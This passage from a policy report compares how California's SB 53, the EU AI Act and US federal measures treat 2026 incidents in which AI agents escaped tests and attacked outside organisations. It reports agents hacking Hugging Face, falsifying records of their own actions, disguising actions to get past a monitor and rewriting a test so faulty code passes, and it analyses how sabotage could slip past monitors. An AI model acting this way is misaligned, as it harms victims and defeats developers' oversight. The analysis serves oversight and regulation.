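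METR's report of 26 August partly answered this by finding that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. That looks like deception by any ordinary definition, but it was on a small scale, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it had little to do with the break-in. If that argument succeeded, the category would cover at most the falsified records, not the attack on Hugging Face.

The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was meant to measure how well agents could complete a specific hacking task in a closed environment, and its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. So the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes SB 53 more loosely, as covering incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation". If Cal OES interpreted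 the law that way, very little in pre-deployment testing would be reportable, but the text doesn't support such a broad exclusion.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to meet is the last, which requires the incident to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that can hack on its own can do more damage, but so can a model that improves in most other ways. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the fifty deaths or billion dollars in damage in the definition.

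There is a stronger case than this suggests that the break-in showed a higher catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and about 700 agents had just done both, attacking a real company. An unexpected break-in clearly shows a higher risk than OpenAI believed existed before the test. But it doesn't show that the actual risk had increased, because the danger was already there. Much therefore depends on which baseline applies, and SB 53 doesn't specify one.

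Arnold and Llerena also object that a company must work out what an incident means before it has to report it, when the purpose of a report is to help officials work that out. The developer may be able to do this from its own logs, but officials can't check its answer if they never receive a report.

### What California officials concluded

At a hearing on the attack on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told a state privacy and consumer protection committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local's account doesn't give his reasons. METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports 16 days later, so Cal OES had reached its view before the evidence of falsified records was public.

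The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this argument would be stronger if criminals had hacked OpenAI. The company's own models carried out this attack, which is much closer to the law's subject.

Cal OES doesn't have the final say, because only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, but it isn't clear whether he is looking at the reporting duty or at other laws. If he decided that the breach was reportable, OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, because the law allows 15 days and the company confirmed its role on 20 July. OpenAI had already told the public by then, so a fine would be more for failing to file a report than for hiding the breach.

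Snow was answering a question about Hugging Face, but the model that OpenAI paused in July fits the wording better. During internal use, outside any evaluation, it deceived its developer by disguising its actions to get around a monitor. The only real doubt is whether this increased catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's incidents fit less well. The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted may have misled the Philadelphia police, but it didn't mislead Anthropic. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because its repeated claims to be in a simulation would have fooled one of Anthropic's monitors. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether the term covers a claim that the model may have believed.

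Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, doubted whether the law was working. She said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for reporting an incident when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If almost nothing meets the threshold, officials will receive almost no reports whether companies obey the law or ignore it. The internal-use summaries should help officials tell whether companies are complying, since they don't depend on an incident, but they are confidential and legislators may not be able to see them.

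Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because it had several ways to trigger a report. The bill's final text partly supports his claim. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, without requiring deception or injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so the same dispute about risk would probably have come up.

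Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to amend that definition themselves.

### What the companies told the European Commission

On 31 July, a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the July incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission quickly, because it announced its role in the attack only a day after confirming it. Anthropic had about a week between finding its first break-ins and disclosing them.

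Telling the Commission about an incident is different from filing a serious incident report under Article 55. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems attack by 18 September, a week after outside researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

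News accounts conflict on whether the Commission received a report about the German wiki incident. TNW, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving one. Euractiv reported eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to have relied on the same remarks by Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". One of them may have misunderstood which incident he meant, so it is unclear whether a report on the wiki exists.

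Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which would explain why it reported the worst case and not RubyGems. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI believes this, it would see nothing to report. The AI Office would need OpenAI's logs to judge whether the belief is correct.

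### Whether OpenAI owed a report

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case make this plausible.

The agents ran on two models, which Arnold and Llerena identify as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the Act covered that model even while its safeguards were switched off for a test, whether or not it covered the other one. But OpenAI said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible and that it never intended to release that model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

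The other is that the agents broke into a real company and obtained its credentials. This counts as a cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Without the Code, the case would be weaker, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this definition undefined or vague. An agent that escaped from its test but did nothing harmful would be hard to classify as a serious incident under either the Code or the Act.

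The wiki incident is close to that situation. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts the Commission's reported confirmation but doubts that the Act required a filing, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. Hennis, who writes for a consultancy, thinks OpenAI had other reasons to file. It had just promised to disclose more, and filing carried fairly little risk, since a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

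This seems the better view of the wiki case on the published facts. It also means that a filing is weak evidence of a legal duty, since a company under public scrutiny may report incidents it didn't have to. The RubyGems case is less clear. Suspending new accounts was a real disruption, but the service found no evidence of stolen credentials.

Hennis adds that the Code requires companies to consider more kinds of events than they must report. A signatory has to reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI may therefore have had to reconsider its precautions after the wiki incident even if it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office. The Code also suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how people are using a model. This might have found the wiki, but it is one of several methods a company may choose.

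### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

These arguments assume that the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Article 2(8) exempts work before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. A regulator could argue that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches a live company. A developer could reply that the phrase describes tests planned for the real world, and that nobody at OpenAI planned for this test to reach it. The developer's reply seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it would be much less convincing from a company that had deliberately connected a test to the live internet, as Anthropic did in some of its evaluations.

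The Commission told MLex in early September that internal use of a model, including this sort of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and he thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risks, argues that no sensible interpretation could exclude such a model from the law.

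Regnier gave a more definite answer in October. He said the Act could apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control had consequences for the EU's internal market, such as a cyberattack, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

Under Regnier's rule, whether the law covers a test depends on how the test turns out. That is acceptable for reporting, which happens after the event, but it is a poor basis for the duties to assess and reduce risks, which a company has to carry out beforehand, when it still expects the test to stay contained. The rule would also exclude incidents without effects in Europe. It would cover an attack on a German website, but probably not the Medicare breach in Australia or the visa applications in the US. Regnier gave this interpretation to journalists, so a company could challenge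 it in court.

Four members of the European Parliament disagree with him. They say the Act doesn't apply to research, development or testing, which leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments, and they want legislators to close the gap. One of them, Brando Benifei, is a principal architect of the Act. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that he also thinks the Act anticipated agents slipping out of control, and that he doubts the AI Office's capacity to enforce it. The Act could have anticipated such agents and still not apply to testing if legislators had released models in mind.

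### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has not settled this dispute, but its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release.

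Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation over their agents' attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This matches the AI Office's stated approach, which The EU AI Act Newsletter describes as informal dialogue first and formal powers if that proves insufficient.

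Constantin had not independently verified the report, and the Commission has not publicly named the companies. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the subjects of the requests in a speech on 14 October. Five days earlier, she had told a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, held to discuss loss of control, that the questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the companies' answers, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

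When the Commission requests information from a company, it must state the legal basis and a deadline. It can fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission can also interview a company's staff, and the AI Office is hiring 38 more people to monitor developers, according to Fortune (2026).

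The AI Office also appears to have the power to request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled in serious cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists this among the office's powers, and the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, has said much the same, according to Agence Europe. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told MLex that the office can't keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. The power to restrict or withdraw a model is of little use, though, against a research prototype that was never on the market, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. For that model, the AI Office would have to rely mainly on fines and demands for safer practices.

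### How the two systems differ in practice

The table applies the two laws to six of the 2026 cases. Cal OES has given an official answer only on the Hugging Face case, and the other judgements are based on the text of the laws and the published facts.

| Case | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Probably reportable as a cybersecurity breach; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
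| OpenAI model that disguised its actions from a monitor | Reportable if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable, with no known harm or breach |
| RubyGems | Probably not, with no known deception of OpenAI | Uncertain; no formal report by 18 September |
| German wiki | Probably not, with no known deception of OpenAI | Probably not; accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report |
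| Medicare portal | Probably not, with no known deception of OpenAI | Probably not, because the effects were in Australia |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Probably not, though Mythos 5's claims are debatable | Possibly, as cybersecurity breaches; Anthropic informed the Commission |

Much of the difference comes from what triggers a report. The Code makes a serious break-in reportable in itself, so the EU system covers attacks on other companies better, while California's law is at least meant to cover a model that deceives its developer. A company that operates in both places has to apply two tests to the same event and could reasonably get opposite answers.

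The model's stage of development hardly matters in California. In Mission Local's report of the August hearing, no official suggested that OpenAI was exempt because its prototype was unreleased. In the EU, a developer's first defence is likely to be that the Act doesn't apply yet, and Regnier's October statement shows that the Commission expects to face that argument.

The state and EU laws differ most in practice in what regulators can find out after an incident. When Cal OES decided that the breach was below the threshold, it had no power under SB 53 to demand more information, and even for a reportable incident the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what such a summary would leave out, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether staff had seen similar incidents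 before. The attorney general can investigate, but he would have to open a case against the company. The AI Office can ask these questions of any provider whose models the Act covers, even if no single incident was reportable. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in the EU, so the AI Office can examine how they run their tests without first proving that the test model was on the market.

Neither the state laws nor the EU rules guarantee an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an outside inquiry after an incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, similarly criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep. As late as 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote that companies were deciding how, when and what to report. The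 AI Office asks its questions weeks or months after an event, so the answers will be only as good as the logs the company chose to save.

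## What the US federal government has asked developers to report

Congress has not passed a law on AI incident reporting. Federal officials have mostly relied on voluntary arrangements and, since October 2026, on a demand of doubtful legal force. The Commerce Department did once compel some developers to report on models before releasing them to the public. From January 2024, they had to hand over "vital information", including safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The requirement came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president control parts of the economy, for example by making companies put defence contracts first.

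The rule applied to developers whose models posed risks to national security. The department wouldn't name these developers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a particular company was complying. Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's rule required companies to report test results even if nothing had gone wrong, so it was more like periodic reporting than incident reporting. Had it still applied in early 2026, officials would probably have learnt about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. They might not have learnt about the Hugging Face attack, because a company can report its agents' scores on a hacking test without describing what the agents did during the test.

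### The August framework and the September accord

The Trump administration drew up a framework for overseeing the most powerful models and presented it to selected companies in early August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Companies had edited a draft, but they couldn't scan or photograph the final copy and have essentially relied on memory since, according to Axios. The framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.

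The framework could still provide for confidential reports, but outsiders can't check because the White House plans to keep the text secret. It was also unclear how a company should approach the government, who would review its models and which models the framework covered. One person told Axios that officials were in effect trusting companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. The state laws at least set a computing power threshold.

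On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* adds that the accord covers precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unintended actions by models.

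None of these terms is a promise to tell the government about an incident. An auditor might find an incident that a company hadn't disclosed, but the terms don't require the auditor to tell the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

### The October demand

The administration took a harder line ten days later. On 4 October Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about visa applications one of its models had submitted. The next day the Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI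 incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the Force considered this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Force's statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement, and public accounts of it cite no statute, whereas Biden's order named the law it relied on.

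The only deadline was "immediately", which could mean immediately after the event or immediately after the company finds out about it. The two can be months apart, since Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

On 17 October, Clayton said that one of the Force's priorities was to establish how companies report incidents, and he cited the visa applications as a reason for considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His remarks suggest that he didn't think a binding duty existed yet, since he was still considering one.

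Companies still have good reasons to comply. Clayton said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, and the government can investigate or prosecute under existing laws. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. The task force will be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December the department published guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises limits on what software may do without human approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Neither the task force nor the guidance created a new offence. The October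 demand is probably best understood as a forceful request, backed by the possibility of an investigation on other grounds.

At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The duty to report immediately therefore existed before there was a settled process for doing so.

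### What the agencies recommend

The day after that meeting, on 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing a document with ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. It is the most detailed federal account of what a developer should do when a model misbehaves before release. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA said the document was aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that the public can't use.

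The work began before the summer's incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. Judging by the passage quoted in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation that month by Raunak and Cihon (2026), the plan mainly addressed what happens to critical services when AI systems fail. By October the agencies were also writing about models that escape their test environments.

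The agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of their examples, including moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, making financial transactions and exploiting a weakness created by human error. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

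This definition is much broader than the four categories in the state laws. It doesn't require an injury, deception or any increase in catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack fits, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack a practice target, not a real company. So does the case of the OpenAI model that disguised its actions from a monitor, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. A company would still have to decide whether its model's actions were "significant".

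The definition leaves out harm that starts with an attacker. If an agent follows instructions that someone hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. They do the same if someone planted a hidden behaviour in the model. Theft of model weights by a human hacker would also fall outside the definition, because the model must be the source of the incident. These exclusions make sense for studying how models behave on their own, but an organisation attacked by an agent will struggle to apply them, because it can't tell whether anyone instructed the agent. Even the developer may need a long investigation to find out.

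#### What to record

The agencies recommend keeping whatever an investigator would need to reconstruct the incident, including the model's weights, intermediate snapshots, the test environment, network logs, and records of actions the agent attempted but the system rejected. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant, and should record the agent's actions and written reasoning.

The agencies' advice would help with two problems from the summer. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions, and the agencies advise developers to keep agents away from the monitoring logs altogether. Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts from other Claude models. The agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, because closely related models may share blind spots.

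Developers should also check whether similar agents were involved, pause them, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay might have exposed the weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet again in July, a day after the company restarted its evaluations, but only if staff had understood what to replay. Before a restart, senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the company should document the decision and write an after-action report. The agencies' advice on evidence is more specific than anything in the three state laws.

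#### Whom to notify

| Recipient | What the developer should share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised, including any it passed through on the way to its target | Notice, then timelines and transcripts for their response teams | Voluntary, unless another law applies |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing law requires, such as reports of cybersecurity incidents | Binding where a law applies |
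| NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre | Control incidents and near misses, with what the agent did and why | Voluntary |
| Other companies involved, such as evaluators and infrastructure providers | Lessons learnt | Voluntary |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible | Voluntary, unless another law applies |

The binding requirements in the table are also the narrowest. They follow existing law, which mostly covers compromised computer systems. The visa applications compromised no systems, so Anthropic might not have had to file a cybersecurity report about them.

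The first row would have mattered most in 2026, when OpenAI was slow to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach and, by the researchers' account, never told RubyGems about its role there. But the agencies can't do anything to a company that ignores their advice. They also didn't say how their channels would fit with the process Michael was designing, so a developer with a near miss to report in late October could have gone to NIST, the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force.

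In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for organisations that train or test agents, not for those the agents attack. The co-founder counts about 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article recommends that potential victims keep their own logs of logins and access tokens, because an agent can't alter records on a system it doesn't control. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sound. Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI to confirm its role, though RubyGems learnt less from its own.

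The practices are voluntary but may acquire some legal weight. National Law Review expects courts and others to use them to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. It also advises companies to have lawyers direct their incident investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is sensible for a company facing lawsuits, but the company will be reluctant to share a report written to stay privileged with NIST or a victim.

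### November and December

The Force took a softer approach when it met on 12 November, a month after warning developers of unspecified consequences if they didn't report. Officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage companies to report serious ones. They worried that the old standards for taking action against companies might be out of date and discourage them from sharing information, according to Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg.

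Accounts differ on who would benefit. According to Bloomberg, AI companies would. UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*, citing Channel NewsAsia, describes ways to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Officials may well have discussed both. The two groups would report different information, since a bank can report a break-in and a developer can report that its agent was responsible.

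Any relief would be limited, since the Force's recommendation to federal agencies wouldn't by itself stop a victim from suing or California's attorney general from investigating. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a separate law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire in December.

Michael told the same meeting that he was making progress on national standards for AI developers to report security incidents, but the Force didn't announce a finished process. Later that month, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills on mandatory reporting and other duties not yet law.

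In early December the companies met officials again and gave dates for carrying out the accord. They promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping their commitments. These dates are for the companies' internal oversight, not for reports to the government. The Force's recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on whether the 120 days began with its creation or its first meeting.

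NIST is working more slowly on general guidance for AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to revise its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It is also considering how companies should change their logging and what technical evidence they should share. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

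### Federal inquiries

Federal investigators can also seek information after an event. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that reports candidly to the Force may be informing the head of an agency already investigating it. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, about seven weeks after the company announced its role.

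## What company documents reveal about internal use

No federal law requires developers to report on their internal models, and the summaries that the largest developers send to California are confidential, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what companies publish. The usual document is the system card, and companies now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues).

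Companies normally publish a system card when they announce or release a model, which is too late to inform outsiders about a model that staff are already using. A model that is never released may not get a card. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments" but allows itself to redact them. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so this promise probably did not cover it.

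### What the rules leave out

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules on what companies must disclose: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found the same three problems in all four: unclear scope, checks at fixed points on systems that keep changing, and unequal information between companies and officials. They described in a table how each set of rules handles these problems but didn't score the rules, so this is a legal reading that another lawyer could dispute. The study also doesn't show what companies disclose in practice.

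The federal bill best illustrates the problem of unclear scope. It would require companies that develop advanced AI for use in interstate commerce to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system that doesn't comply, and it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. The ban therefore wouldn't affect a company that ignored the requests and used its best model only internally.

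Fixed checks are a problem because staff don't need a stable version of a model as customers do. Kwon and Casper's worry that small changes can add up would apply if a company assessed a system in January, then trained it further every day in February while giving it new tools. One assessed model can also become several variants that develop separately.

Unequal information makes both problems worse, because officials can't ask about a system they don't know exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki, which partly contradicts Kwon and Casper's view that internal use produces no signals outside the company. But their view still seems right for a model that stays on its developer's computers, such as the one that disguised its actions from OpenAI's monitor.

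Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing between them. Duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on its work or whether it can reach sensitive systems. This targets the risk well, but officials would depend on the company for that information. A limit on the total computing power a model uses while running would be easier to verify, though it might not correspond to the risk.

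### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues proposed 15 questions, in four categories, that a useful disclosure about internal use would answer. They based the questions on research about internal use and on what companies already put in system cards. They didn't count how many companies already answer the questions, so the list doesn't measure current practice.

| Category | Questions | Examples |
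|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 4 | How internal models differ from public ones; what share of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones |
| Usage | 3 | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering |
| Safety mitigations | 3 | How the company monitors the models; whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors |
| Governance | 5 | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond |

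If companies won't answer everything, the paper recommends starting with four items: which behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models, what safety measures are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Some information about internal use is already public. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. These disclosures are scattered across documents and measure different things, so outsiders can't easily use them to compare companies.

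Charnock and colleagues also consider how reporting could harm companies. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal models could prompt competitors to speed up their own work. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid it. The researchers think confidential reporting would manage most of these risks, but admit that confidentiality doesn't help a company whose real worry is that the regulator will find its practices inadequate.

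The list's main weakness is that none of its 15 questions is about what has gone wrong. The paper says that information about recent incidents would be useful, but a company could answer every question in the table without mentioning one. In early July 2026, OpenAI could have described its monitoring in detail and left out the message board that its staff had traced in late June. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running and for how long, but gave this a lower priority. That question probably deserves a higher priority, because officials who don't know which systems exist can't tell whether a disclosure is complete.

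### A filled-in risk report

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's template, by Delaney and colleagues, goes further and sets out the evidence a developer should give to show that internal use is acceptably safe. It covers models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For each, the developer discusses means (could the model or person cause serious harm?), motive (would they try to?) and opportunity (would the company's controls let them?). The developer has to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI that is already public.

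Suppose a company has an unreleased model that writes code and runs experiments for training its successor. The template puts the model in scope because it is more capable than anything the company has released. There is no earlier safety argument to update, so the company must write a full one. The part about the model's own behaviour might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | What the company reports | What follows |
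|---|---|---|
| Means | The model completes 60 percent of a sample of engineering tasks from the company's own code, against 35 percent for its best public model. During training, a grader saw the model's written reasoning by mistake. | The company can't argue that the model is too weak to do damage, and its reasoning may be a less reliable guide to its plans. |
| Motive | In 400 staged chances to break a rule unobserved, the model took two. Staff logged 11 worrying cases in real use, including one where it rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass. | The model rarely breaks rules in tests, but it may have recognised some of them as tests. |
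| Opportunity | The model can edit training code but can't extend its own access. Human experts review 70 percent of its edits. An AI monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage. | The controls would stop most sabotage, but not all of it. |

The grading mistake is realistic. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two occasions when Anthropic accidentally trained models, including Mythos Preview, this way.

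The monitor missed 4 of 50 acts of sabotage, or 8 percent, and nobody reviews 30 percent of the edits. If reviewers catch all the sabotage they see and every edit is equally likely to be sabotaged, about 2.4 percent of attempts would get past both checks. But if a model could identify the unreviewed edits and sabotaged only those, 8 percent of attempts would succeed. With only 50 trials, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent.

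The template requires the company to present the strongest counterargument to its own conclusion. The company should therefore either report the 8 percent and explain why it still considers the risk acceptable, or have humans review every edit to training code. It should also explain anything it leaves out, such as a repeat of a study on whether the model helps people make biological weapons, which it might have skipped because a recent one is still valid. In a confidential annex, the company would state how many employees can use a version without safety filters and how it vets them.

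Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first as models improve, and in this example those arguments have already failed. Arguments from opportunity need repeated testing because controls can fail in unexpected ways. Delaney and colleagues also expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is the hardest of the three to measure.

A report like this would give an official far more information than the state laws require, but it deals with intentional or goal-directed behaviour and excludes failures that happen because a task is too hard for the model. Anthropic at first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure, and a developer who took that view might leave out similar incidents. The template reduces this problem by setting a deliberately low threshold for logging anything worrying that staff observe.

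Many of its recommendations come from reports Anthropic has already published. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In May, METR published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for over two months, which shows that an outside review of one report can easily be out of date before it is finished.

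### What companies promise to report

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies' public commitments on incidents. For the winter 2025 edition, its staff looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents and any promise to tell a government about a dangerous model. They found no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For three Chinese companies, the comparison mainly lists Chinese rules on reporting unlawful content, which have little to do with models misbehaving in tests.

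Two of the companies had promised to notify governments about dangerous models. Anthropic said it would tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's standard protections, and Google said it would "aim to share" information if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises depended on what a model could do, so neither clearly covered an incident with a model below the company's threshold. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained its promise.

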